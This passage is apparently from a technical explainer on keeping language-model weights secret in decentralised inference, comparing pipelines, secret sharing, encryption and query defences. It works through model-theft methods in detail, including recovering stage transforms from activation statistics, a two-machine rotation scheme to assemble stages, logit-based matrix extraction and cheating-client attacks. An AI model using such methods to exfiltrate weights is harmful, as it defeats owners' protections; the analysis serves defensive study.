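The sign is wrong, so the correct eigenvector is (−0.8, 0.6). The component along (0.6, 0.8) is −1 instead of 1, so the other eigenvector is (−0.6, −0.8). These are the two rows of the bridge, which the thief has found without seeing the same input twice.

The thief can determine each sign separately, without trying all 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations of signs for 2,048 dimensions. If the rows of E are the eigenvectors from the first time, and the rows of E′ are the matching eigenvectors from the second with their signs corrected, then B = EᵀE′.

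Drawing the rotations uniformly at random protects a weight matrix seen in isolation, but a participant also sees activations and can compare their statistics with those from another time.

For the method to work exactly, several conditions would have to hold:

- The transforms must be orthogonal, as they mainly are in UPMs. Stretching would change the eigenvalues.
- The model must not be learning between the two times. This is true during inference.
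- The inputs must come from the same distribution. If the network served mostly programmers in March and mostly students in June, the covariance would change for reasons unrelated to the transforms.
- The eigenvalues must be distinct. If the activations varied equally in two directions, the covariance could not show how the network had rotated those directions into each other.
- The mean must have a measurable component along every eigenvector. Where it does not, the thief would need another statistic, such as whether the activations are skewed to one side.

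The thief must also see enough data to tell neighbouring eigenvalues apart. For a rough estimate, suppose the 2,048 eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and the largest is 1,000 times the smallest, so that neighbouring ones differ by about 0.3%. If the activations were independent and normally distributed, the thief would need roughly 30 million tokens at each of the two times to estimate each eigenvector to within about 10%. A machine running at 1,000 tokens a second would process 30 million in a little over eight hours.

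The thief could still collect that much data with a morphing step every 30 seconds. While they hold a stage, they take part in the morphing steps at its boundaries and see the transforms, so they can convert everything they record into one set of coordinates. They lack only the transforms between their two stays, which the covariances would reveal.

Real activations are messier than this calculation assumes. Tokens from the same text are related, so they provide less information than independent samples. Many of the small eigenvalues may also be too close together for the thief to separate. But errors in directions with very little variation may have little effect on the model's answers. The thief also doesn't need a perfect bridge, because an approximate one could be a far better starting point for training than the stitched model with a perplexity above 60,000.

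If the method worked, it would undermine much of the protection a UPM adds to a plain pipeline. A thief would no longer have to collect every stage within three consecutive time steps. They could visit the stages over months, record ordinary traffic and calculate the bridges afterwards. The list of eigenvalues could show them which stages were neighbours, although participants are not told which stage they hold. Checks for invented activations would not catch the thief, who would follow the protocol throughout.

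Long and colleagues did not test an attack that uses statistics from different inputs, and no one appears to have published a test of one on UPMs. The argument is therefore a reason for doubt rather than a demonstrated break. The attack could fail if real inputs change too much over time or if too many eigenvalues are nearly equal.

Transforms that stretch the activations would defeat this simple version, but they also make rounding errors grow much faster. They might still fail against a thief who rescaled both sets of activations to vary equally in every direction, which would leave only an unknown rotation, and then looked for that rotation in statistics other than the covariance.

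Researchers could run an initial test without a decentralised network. They could take the published weights of Llama 3.2 1B, record activations at one boundary for two different sets of texts, rotate one set of activations by a known random matrix, and measure how much of the matrix they could recover.

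## What happens when participants collude, or leave and come back?

Any method that spreads a model over several machines fails to keep the weights secret if enough operators pool their data. They can follow the protocol and combine their saved data afterwards without the honest participants noticing. The methods differ in how many operators this takes and in whether data saved at different times can be combined to recover the weights.

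### Who has to combine?

When two servers each hold one additive share of every weight, as in *SecP-Tuning*, their operators can add the shares and read the model. Either operator can also collude with the dealer, who supplies the random numbers. In the earlier multiplication with a Beaver triple, both machines obtained d = w − a = 84. The dealer made the triple, so it knows that a is 23. If either operator gives d to the dealer, the dealer can compute 84 + 23 = 107, which is the weight 7 modulo 100. Any two of the three parties can therefore read the weights. In Sigma, the provider already has the weights, so the collusion that would expose them is between the dealer and the customer.

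Puma has no dealer, but any two of its three machines together hold all three shares. A fourth machine would not necessarily help, since according to Zhang and colleagues, the existing honest-majority protocols for three and four parties tolerate one corrupted party. Shamir sharing scales better, since recovering a weight from polynomials of degree t takes t + 1 participants. The earlier group of 11 withstands three colluders when each polynomial carries three weights, but four or five could narrow the weights down and six could recover them.

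If the owner has encrypted the weights under FHE, the host must collude with the key holder to recover them, or with as many members of a key-holding group as decryption requires. A host that holds readable weights doesn't need to collude with anyone. In *SLIP*, the host must collude with someone who can read the trusted machine.

To recover all the weights in a pipeline, colluding machines need one member in every stage, and adding spare copies of a stage does not raise that number. With ten stages of ten machines each, ten of the 100 machines are enough if each comes from a different stage. If the same 100 machines held Shamir shares of degree 49, recovering the weights would take 50 of them.

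### An attacker who moves

These numbers assume that the set of colluding participants stays fixed. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studies an attacker that moves between machines in a network. In any round, it controls at most a fixed fraction of the machines, because their operators detect infections as fast as it causes new ones. Over many rounds, it may infect every machine. The paper shows that the network can still compute reliably if it does the work with enough redundancy.

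Ordinary secret sharing gives this attacker unlimited time to collect shares. It can copy one, lose access, and copy another a year later. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how to remove this advantage by changing the shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. If a secret has to last five years and the servers refresh its shares every week, the attacker has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough servers.

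To refresh the shares, each participant draws a random polynomial that equals 0 at 0 and sends every other participant its value there. Everyone adds the numbers they receive to their old share. Take the earlier weight of 7, which three participants share with the line 7 + 30z modulo 101. They draw the lines 12z, 50z and 81z:

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 37 | 67 | 97 |
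| From participant 1's line, 12z | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| From participant 2's line, 50z | 50 | 100 | 49 |
| From participant 3's line, 81z | 81 | 61 | 41 |
| New share | 79 | 50 | 21 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 72z, so any two of them still give 7. An attacker who copied participant 1's share before the refresh and participant 2's share after it would hold 37 and 50. The line through those two shares is 24 + 13z, which gives a weight of 24 instead of 7. No other calculation would help, because for every possible weight there is an old line through 37 and a new line through 50.

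An attacker inside participant 1 during the refresh sees 12, 50 and 81. In this small example, those numbers are the slopes of the three lines, so the attacker could convert any participant's old share into a new one. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a server that is corrupt during a refresh as corrupt in the periods before and after it. Their scheme is secure if the attacker controls at most k of the n servers in any one period, where k is less than n/2.

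Participants also have to erase their old shares, and nobody can check that they do. If two of the three kept their shares from the same week, they could recover the weight ten years later. A malicious participant might distribute a polynomial that isn't 0 at 0, which would change the weight. Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with verifiable secret sharing, in which each participant publishes commitments that let the others check the numbers they receive.

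### Replacing the participants

Their scheme refreshes the shares of a fixed group of servers. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) explains why a participant that leaves for good can't safely pass its share to a replacement. Suppose five machines share a secret so that any three can recover it, and an attacker can control two machines at a time. The attacker first controls machines 1 and 2. Machines 2 and 3 then leave and give their shares to replacements, and the attacker moves to those replacements. It now has the shares of machines 1, 2 and 3, which are enough to recover the secret.

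A safe handover splits each old share again instead of passing it on. *Pivot* (2026) describes the steps for a cryptographic key, and they work the same way for a weight. Suppose participants 1 and 2 hold 79 and 50. Extending their line back to 0 gives 2 × 79 − 50 = 108, or 7 modulo 101. Participant 1 calculates 2 × 79 = 158, or 57, and participant 2 calculates −50, or 51. Each hides its result as the constant term of a fresh line, say 57 + 20z and 51 + 33z, and sends one value from that line to each of three new participants. The new participants add the values they receive and get 60, 12 and 65. These shares lie on the line 7 + 53z, so they encode the same weight, but no machine has reconstructed it. The old participants can also give the new group a different threshold by changing the degree of the fresh polynomials.

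*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) made the handover practical for large groups. An attacker may control t machines in the old committee and another t in the new one, so the protocol raises the number of shares needed to recover the secret to 2t + 1 during the handover. It uses a polynomial in two variables, with degree t in one and 2t in the other. The committees switch to the second variable for the handover and back to the first afterwards. For a committee of 101, moving one 32-byte secret takes 2.3 megabytes of traffic, compared with 5.3 gigabytes for the best earlier protocol with a committee of about the same size. With 100 machines spread over several continents, a handover took about 4.5 seconds.

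### Moving 70 billion weights

A language model is a much larger secret. At 8 bytes per share, one participant's shares of 70 billion weights fill 560 gigabytes.

Refreshing the shares need not take much network traffic if the machines stay the same. Two machines with additive shares could agree on a short random seed, which is all they would need to exchange, and each could expand it into the same list of random numbers, one per weight. One machine would then add these numbers to its shares, and the other would subtract them.

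New machines, however, need their own shares. Suppose any six members of an 11-machine committee can recover the weights. With the method from *Pivot*, six old members each send 560 gigabytes to each of 11 new members, for a total of 37 terabytes. Each old member would need about 14 hours to send its part over a gigabit connection. CHURP's figure for 101 machines implies far more traffic. Even with four weights in each 32-byte secret, the committee would have to transfer 17.5 billion secrets, which would take about 40 petabytes of traffic.

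Batching would reduce this. *Storing and retrieving secrets on a blockchain* (2022) presents a scheme that hands over many secrets together. Maram and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Baron and others whose traffic per secret doesn't grow with the committee's size, but consider it impractical because it runs a further secure computation inside groups of hundreds of machines. Even with batching, the new members still have to receive their shares, which without packing total 6.2 terabytes for 11 members.

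A committee might also have to change in the middle of a calculation. *Fluid MPC* (Choudhuri, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes protocols in which a participant can leave after a single round of messages. Each committee does a little of the work and passes the intermediate state to the next one. The paper lists a small state among its main requirements, since every committee has to transfer all of it. Model weights would make the state large, and they have to stay in it because the network needs them again for every token. If a token took 8,000 rounds, as in the earlier estimate for an 80-layer model, and each round ended with a 37-terabyte handover, one token would generate about 300 petabytes of traffic. Committees could instead serve for a day or a week, but their members would then have to stay for that long.

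Participants also send more data for each multiplication when committees change. According to *The Cost of Fluidity* (Zhang, Zhang and Magri, 2026), the most efficient earlier protocols for changing participants sent over ten times as much data as ordinary MPC. The paper's own protocol sends 9.3n numbers per multiplication among n semi-honest participants, and 37.3n if some may be malicious. With 11 participants and 70 billion separate multiplications per token, that would be 57 terabytes per token in the semi-honest case and 230 in the malicious case. A protocol that added up products before communicating would send less.

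Other researchers hide who is on the committee. In Gentry, Halevi and colleagues' *YOSO* ("You Only Speak Once"), each role in the calculation ends after sending a single message, so an attacker watching the network can identify the machine only after its role is over. Kolby, Ravi and Yakoubov (2022), in *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup*, note that the traffic can grow more slowly than the number of available machines, even when almost half of them are corrupt. But *SCALES*, which proposes a modified design, describes YOSO as too resource-intensive to be practical. Benhamouda and colleagues (2020), in *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?*, use small anonymous committees only to store a secret, and tolerate an attacker who controls roughly a quarter of the participants at any time.

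Encrypted weights suit a changing group much better. With threshold decryption, the members split only the FHE key among themselves, and the encrypted weights can stay where they are. A key share of a few megabytes replaces 560 gigabytes. Computing under encryption is still as slow as before.

### The chance of collecting a matching set

A morphing step resembles a refresh, because both make copies from different times incompatible. But an old share is just a random number, and combining it with a new one reveals nothing about the secret. An old UPM stage is a working block of layers with readable weights, so a thief with mismatched stages lacks only a way to connect them. The protection therefore depends heavily on how likely a thief is to collect stages that match.

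Long and colleagues estimate this for a network with S stages and R copies of each. An attacker owns a fraction p of all the machines, and the network assigns a randomly chosen machine to each copy at every time step. The chance that the attacker holds none of the R copies of a given stage is (1 − p)ᴿ at one step and (1 − p)ᴿᵀ over T steps.

Without transforms, copies from any time fit together, so the attacker needs each stage at least once:

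P = [1 − (1 − p)ᴿᵀ]ˢ ≈ (pRT)ˢ.

With transforms, a participant knows the bridge only between one step and the next. The attacker can therefore convert copies to a common time only if they come from three consecutive steps. Let q be the chance of holding a given stage at least once in three steps:

q = 1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ ≈ 3pR.

Under partial incompatibility, the attacker can match each pair of neighbouring stages at a different time. A given window of three steps provides a given pair with probability q². There are T − 2 such windows and S − 1 pairs, so

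P = [1 − (1 − q²)ᵀ⁻²]ˢ⁻¹ ≈ [(T − 2)(3pR)²]ˢ⁻¹.

Transformers have full incompatibility because of their skip connections. All S stages must then come from the same window:

P = 1 − (1 − qˢ)ᵀ⁻² ≈ (T − 2)(3pR)ˢ.

Take ten stages, ten copies of each, and a step every 30 seconds for a year, or 1,051,200 steps. With 0.1% of the machines, q is 0.0296, and the attacker gets all ten stages in a given window with probability 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 1%, q is 0.260 and the probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The exact expressions give:

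| | Attacker with 0.1% | Attacker with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No transforms: time to a 50% chance | 2.3 hours | 14 minutes |
| Partial incompatibility: time to a 50% chance | 25 hours | 19 minutes |
| Full incompatibility: time to a 50% chance | 1.3 billion years | 5.5 months |
| Full incompatibility: chance within a year | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 78% |

With ten times as many machines, an attacker's chance of theft rises from one in two billion to probable, because the formula raises the attacker's share to the tenth power. The approximation for full incompatibility gives a reasonable result for the smaller attacker, 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the larger one it gives 6.2, which can't be a probability, because the approximation is valid only when the result is far below 1. The exact expression gives 78% for the larger attacker. It treats overlapping windows as independent, but correcting for that lowers the result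 only to about 76%.

Extra copies of each stage also help the attacker. If the network grew from ten copies to 20, an attacker who still had 1% of the machines would get a complete set about once a day. Long and colleagues note that the odds are very low only if R, the number of copies, remains small, but the owner of a successful service would want more copies.

### How realistic is the lottery?

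The formulas assume that the pool of machines is much larger than the number of places and that the attacker has far fewer machines than there are places. These assumptions conflict when the attacker has 1% of the pool. In a pool of 10,000, the attacker has 100 machines, as many as the whole network needs. In a pool of 1,000, the attacker has ten, and a direct calculation gives a chance of about one in three instead of 78%. An attacker with 0.1% of the smaller pool has a single machine, which cannot hold ten stages in three steps.

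A real network also would not reassign every place every 30 seconds. For a model with 70 billion weights in ten stages, each machine would have to download a new 14-gigabyte stage in that time, which requires a connection of 3.7 gigabits a second. Long and colleagues themselves recommend letting machines keep their stage once they have one, and giving priority to the newcomers that have waited longest.

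The two-step wait for newcomers keeps a returning machine's old and new stages out of the same three-step window. It does not affect machines that are in the network at the same time.

Keeping the same stage also reduces the number of draws. If the attacker's machines get new random places once a day, the attacker has 365 chances a year instead of a million. For an attacker with 1% of the machines, the chance of holding all ten stages at once at some point in the year falls to about 1 in 43 million. To have a 50% chance, the attacker would need about 7% of the machines.

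But the three-step limit assumes that a participant knows only the transform from one step to the next, and a participant who keeps a stage for a month can save a month of transforms. Two machines could use this to work their way along the pipeline:

1. Machine A gets stage 1 and machine B gets stage 2. They save copies from the same step, which fit together.
2. A leaves. B stays and records every transform at its boundary with stage 3.
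3. A rejoins as often as necessary until it gets stage 3, and saves a copy.
4. B applies the recorded transforms to the exit side of its old copy. This copy still fits the old stage 1 and now also fits the new stage 3.
5. B leaves and tries to get stage 4, while A stays and records the transforms at that boundary.

The skip connections do not prevent this, because B knows every transform on the right and can apply them to the matrix S while leaving the left side unchanged. The machines can also tell when they are neighbours because both receive the same transform, even though the network doesn't number the stages.

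If the network assigns stages at random, each rejoining machine has a one-in-ten chance of getting the stage it needs. Collecting all ten would take about 100 placements, which is four days at one an hour or a little over three months at one a day. The waiting period adds a minute to each attempt.

Long and colleagues do not analyse an attacker who saves the transforms from a long stay, and nobody appears to have tried this method. They point out that when few machines are waiting, one that leaves and rejoins will probably get its old place back. That would slow the attack, but other participants also leave, which opens up their places. The Pluralis-8B training run would have had many vacancies because so many clients left and returned. Moving everyone more often would shorten the stays but give attackers more chances to be assigned a new place, so the network can't fix both problems just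 by changing how long machines stay.

Proof of identity could help more. A UPM already requires proof of hardware, which stops an attacker from inventing a thousand participants without machines. But the attacker can still bring the same machine back under another name, and the method above needs only two machines. Checking passports or company records would make returning harder, though it would not stop several real people from working together. Long and colleagues mention central authentication as a possible deterrent but reject it because of the constraints it would place on an open network.

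### When most participants are honest

An honest majority is enough for Puma and for Shamir sharing with a suitable threshold, at least against semi-honest attackers. Long and colleagues also assume an honest majority and call this a standard cryptographic assumption, but it guarantees much less in a pipeline, because a thief needs only one of the ten machines in each stage.

Even without waiting for a lucky draw, a large minority would probably have the whole model. If the network fills its 100 places at random, the chance that a coalition holds every stage at a given moment is [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰]¹⁰:

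| Coalition's share of the machines | Chance of holding all ten stages at once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 49% | 99% |

An outsider could also bribe operators. If the outsider approached them in random order and all of them accepted, the outsider would need to bribe 25 of the 100 on average to cover every stage.

Random committees can go wrong in MPC too, because the majority has to be honest in each committee, not just in the pool. If 10% of the pool is dishonest, a random committee of 11 has a dishonest majority about once in 3,400 draws. With a new committee every day, there is a 10% chance of drawing at least one dishonest majority within a year. A committee of 101 makes the risk negligible but has to move far more data. In a UPM, by contrast, adding machines to each stage makes the model easier to steal.

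The table assumes that all the machines do their calculations correctly and that attackers only save and combine data.

| Approach | Coalition that gets the weights | What leaving and returning adds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers and a dealer | Any two of the three | One attacker can visit both servers in turn, unless they refresh their shares | Exact copy |
| Puma | Any two of three machines | Two different positions at different times are enough without a refresh | Exact copy |
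| Shamir sharing, degree t | Any t + 1 participants | Shares add up over the years without a refresh, but only within one period with it | Exact copy, or nothing below the threshold |
| FHE with encrypted weights | The host and enough key holders | Key shares add up unless the group refreshes them | Near-exact copy |
| FHE with readable weights | The host alone | Nothing | Exact copy |
| *SLIP* | The host and anyone who can read the trusted machine | The host gets the same exposed weights again | Exact copy |
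| Plain pipeline | One machine in every stage | Stages from any time fit once training is over | Working copy within hours or days if places change often |
| UPM | One machine in every stage within three steps | Stages from separate visits don't fit, but two machines that take turns staying might connect them | Working copy, or mismatched stages to repair |

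## What can be copied from the answers alone?

A thief who can't find anyone to collude with can still buy access to the model and study its answers. Cryptographic proofs do not rule this out. Zhu and colleagues, for example, prove only that their protocol "leaks nothing beyond the prescribed output". A UPM has the same limitation, because its transforms are designed to leave the answers unchanged.

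Some attacks use the answers to calculate actual weights. Others use them to train a new model that behaves like the original.

### Calculating the last matrix

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last weight matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in query fees respectively. This matrix turns the model's final activations into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary has far more entries than there are activations, the logits cannot all vary independently.

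Suppose a model has two final activations and three tokens, and its last matrix W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (2, 3) give the logits (2, 3, 5), and (4, 1) gives (4, 1, 5). The logits for any other prompt are a combination of these two lists. For example, the logits (1, 1, 2) are 0.3 times the first list plus 0.1 times the second. A thief who sees only logits can count the independent lists and conclude that the model's width is 2. Using the two lists as columns gives a matrix with rows (2, 4), (3, 1) and (5, 5), which is WG, the secret matrix multiplied by an unknown 2 by 2 matrix G. The real attack does the same with thousands of prompts and uses a singular value decomposition to separate the pattern from rounding errors.

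OpenAI returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens rather than the logits, and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. Suppose a customer adds 10 to an unlikely token's logit and sees a log-probability of −1.4 for it and −0.9 for the usual top token. The biased logit is 0.5 below the top token's, so without the bias it would be 10.5 below. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives every logit relative to the top token's.

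OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The stolen matrix is also a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B it would have 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers because of the nonlinear functions between layers.

### Later attacks on the weights

The final normalisation step reveals a little more about the last layer. It gives every activation vector the same length before the model stretches and rotates it, so the logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted this ellipse for a model with a million weights and a width of 64, and recovered the stretching and rotation accurately. But the fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 8,192 would need about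 four trillion times as much computation.

Rounding can also reveal information. Biases and the model's choice of token normally reveal only the differences between logits, so a constant added to all of them stays hidden. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) shows how to find that constant under certain conditions. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. In three-digit decimal arithmetic, 9.85 + 0.01 is 9.86, but 10.2 + 0.01 is still 10.2. A customer can raise the bias until the logit crosses a point where the rounding becomes coarser, and then calculate the logit's original value. This helps recover WG, but still only for the last layer.

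Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) also recovered an attention step in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, using a model with a single attention head, meaning one set of attention weights. In the smallest case, the model has two secret numbers, here v = 3 and w = 0.5. A one-token input of 1 returns v, because there is nothing else to attend to. The two-token input (2, 1) returns 4.867, so the attention on the first token is (4.867 − 3)/3 = 0.622, and inverting the softmax gives w = 0.5. For a model of width d, the number of queries grows with d².

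This method requires a customer who can submit any numbers, but a language model accepts only tokens. It also fails when there are several heads, because different weights can then produce exactly the same answers. That ambiguity would not protect the model's owner, since a thief needs only an equivalent model.

Progress on recovering complete networks has been limited to simpler designs. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) presents the first complete attack whose running time grows only polynomially for networks that use ReLU, the function max(x, 0). If the interface returns only a label, the difficulty can grow exponentially with depth, according to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes a label-only attack that is several orders of magnitude faster, but the largest network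 it names in its tests is LeNet-5, a small image classifier. None of these methods recovers a second layer of a production language model.

### Training on the answers

A thief who wants only the model's abilities does not need to steal its weights. In distillation, the thief collects the model's answers to many prompts and trains another model to produce similar ones. The thief can start with a published model instead of training one from scratch.

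The copies can be good, though the evidence mostly concerns specialised models. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports that models built from BERT accurately imitated commercial systems from OpenAI and Cohere that turn text into lists of numbers for search. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that copies of a medical language model, made using only harmless questions, kept its medical skills but lost its safety behaviour. A distilled copy can therefore closely match the original on what the thief's prompts cover but differ considerably elsewhere.

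For the largest models, the evidence comes from a dispute between governments. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that distillation considerably reduced the companies' development time and spending. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

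China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said AI companies worldwide, including American ones, commonly use distillation. It accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP.

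The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of both DeepSeek models. The agencies may have meant later versions. More importantly, a list of the models a company queried doesn't show how much it copied. Measuring that would require comparing Kimi K3 with a version trained without Claude's answers.

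If the agencies are right about the savings, distillation limits what any protection of the weights can achieve. For example, if a thief could match a UPM by distillation for 30% of the compute needed to train it, the excludability ratio would be at most 0.3, however hard it was to retrain mismatched stages.

### A client that cheats

An interactive protocol can make the weights easier to steal than they would be without encryption. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that Lehmkuhl and colleagues published in 2021 along with Muse, a system designed to stop it. The attack works on two-party protocols that are secure only against semi-honest parties. A client that departs from the protocol can reconstruct all the weights with far fewer queries than an ordinary customer would need.

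The client can do this because it holds a share of every intermediate value. In the earlier hybrid example, the client had 54 and the server had 58, which are shares of the activation 12 modulo 100. If the client changes its share to 59, the rest of the network computes with 17 instead, and the server cannot detect the change.

*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) shows how a client can recover an activation even if it sees only the final label. The client subtracts a number before a ReLU and adds it back afterwards. Suppose the activation is 12. Subtracting 10 gives max(12 − 10, 0) + 10 = 12, so nothing changes. Subtracting 15 gives max(12 − 15, 0) + 15 = 15, so later layers receive a different value. The client uses an input on the borderline between two labels, so that even a slight change in this value shows in the label. By finding the number above which the label changes, the client learns that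 the activation is 12. Once it knows the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix, it can solve linear equations for the weights.

On ResNet-18, an image classifier, this took fewer than 50 queries per weight on average, with an average error below 0.03%. The model has about 11.7 million weights, so a full copy could require more than half a billion queries.

The attack from the Muse paper needs far fewer queries, because it uses the scores for all the classes and shifts the activations to make the network linear. Chen and Fan list it at 1/n queries per weight, where n is apparently the number of classes, so each query to a ten-class classifier would reveal ten weights. For ordinary customers who see the same scores, they list direct attacks that take about 10 to 200 queries per weight. Those attacks worked on networks of at most four layers, compared with ten for the Muse attack. The comparison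 is rough because the networks differ, and none of these figures is for a language model.

Protocols secure against malicious clients remove this advantage. With authentication codes, the server can detect an altered share and stop, so the client learns no more than an ordinary customer. Muse, one such protocol, required at least 15 times the computation and communication of Delphi, a similar semi-honest system. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) was up to 11.4 times as fast as Muse, and faster than the leading semi-honest system of the time. SIMC 2.0 is 2.3 to 4.3 times as fast as SIMC on several image models.

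Inference entirely under FHE avoids the problem differently, because the customer handles no intermediate values. In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) count this among FHE's advantages over interactive protocols. Zhu and colleagues' hybrid system, EncFormer, gives the customer a share at every switch and assumes that the customer is semi-honest, so it may be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

*SONNI* (2025) describes an undetectable way to steal a model that runs under FHE on a third party's server. The attack works even with multi-key encryption.

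### What a participant sees besides the answers

A UPM participant can also be a customer, in which case it sees both the answers and the activations that pass through its machine. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token of an answer carries at most 17 bits of information, while an activation vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers takes up 32,768 bits. Much of that is redundant, but a student model can still learn far more from the activations about how the original reached its answer. The participant also has a working stage of the model, so it could train only the remaining layers.

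Some stages reveal more than others. In an ordinary pipeline, the machine with the first stage receives the prompt and then each token of the answer as the model generates it. At 1,000 tokens a second, it would receive a billion tokens in less than 12 days without sending a query. The machine with the last stage holds the matrix that Carlini and colleagues had to calculate, and has access to every logit. A network could reserve these two stages for trusted operators, as Pluralis did in its 8-billion-weight training run.

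Someone who holds stages 1 and 3 at the same time could also see what enters and leaves stage 2, if the same requests pass through both machines. They could then train a replacement for stage 2 alone, which may be much easier than repairing a whole model of mismatched stages.

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) tested a related attack on small image transformers. Their attacker could choose the inputs to one feed-forward block and see its exact outputs. They changed the inputs slightly and measured how the outputs curved, which took 8,193 queries for a width of 64. This recovered the directions of the block's first weight matrix with an average cosine similarity above 0.91. They then fitted the block's remaining weights, and the resulting model agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

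One set of measurements takes 2d² + 1 queries, or about 8.4 million when the width d is 2,048. The network might detect millions of nearly identical inputs, and a UPM stage also contains attention and normalisation. The experiment therefore shows that activations can make copying easier, but not how much easier in a UPM. Long and colleagues did not report training a copy on recorded activations.

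### Defences at the query interface

The owner can make answers less informative by withholding logits and log-probabilities. Removing the bias option, or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, would stop the attack by Carlini and colleagues. Forbidding customers to use biases and log-probabilities together would make the attack about ten times as expensive. If customers need the logits, the owner could transform them as *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes, to remove information that helps a student model but isn't needed to identify the chosen token. None of these measures stops a thief from training a model on the text of the answers.

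Noise and rounding at first greatly reduced the accuracy of Hasan and Vassilev's attack, but larger changes to the inputs brought the average similarity back to about 0.91.

Limits on queries work only if the owner can tell customers apart. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. The agencies therefore recommend looking for patterns across accounts and sharing the results between companies.

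Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of copying, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limit. Providers can then give suspected accounts less detailed reasoning or move them to a weaker model without telling them. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and might never find out why.

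Owners can combine these defences with either cryptography or partition. A service that encrypts prompts can still check identities and count queries, but it can't search the prompts for suspicious content. It would also have to build any noise or rounding into the encrypted calculation. Participants in a UPM can inspect prompts where they enter the network, but they would have to agree on who does this. Restrictions on customers don't stop a participant from recording activations from other people's queries.
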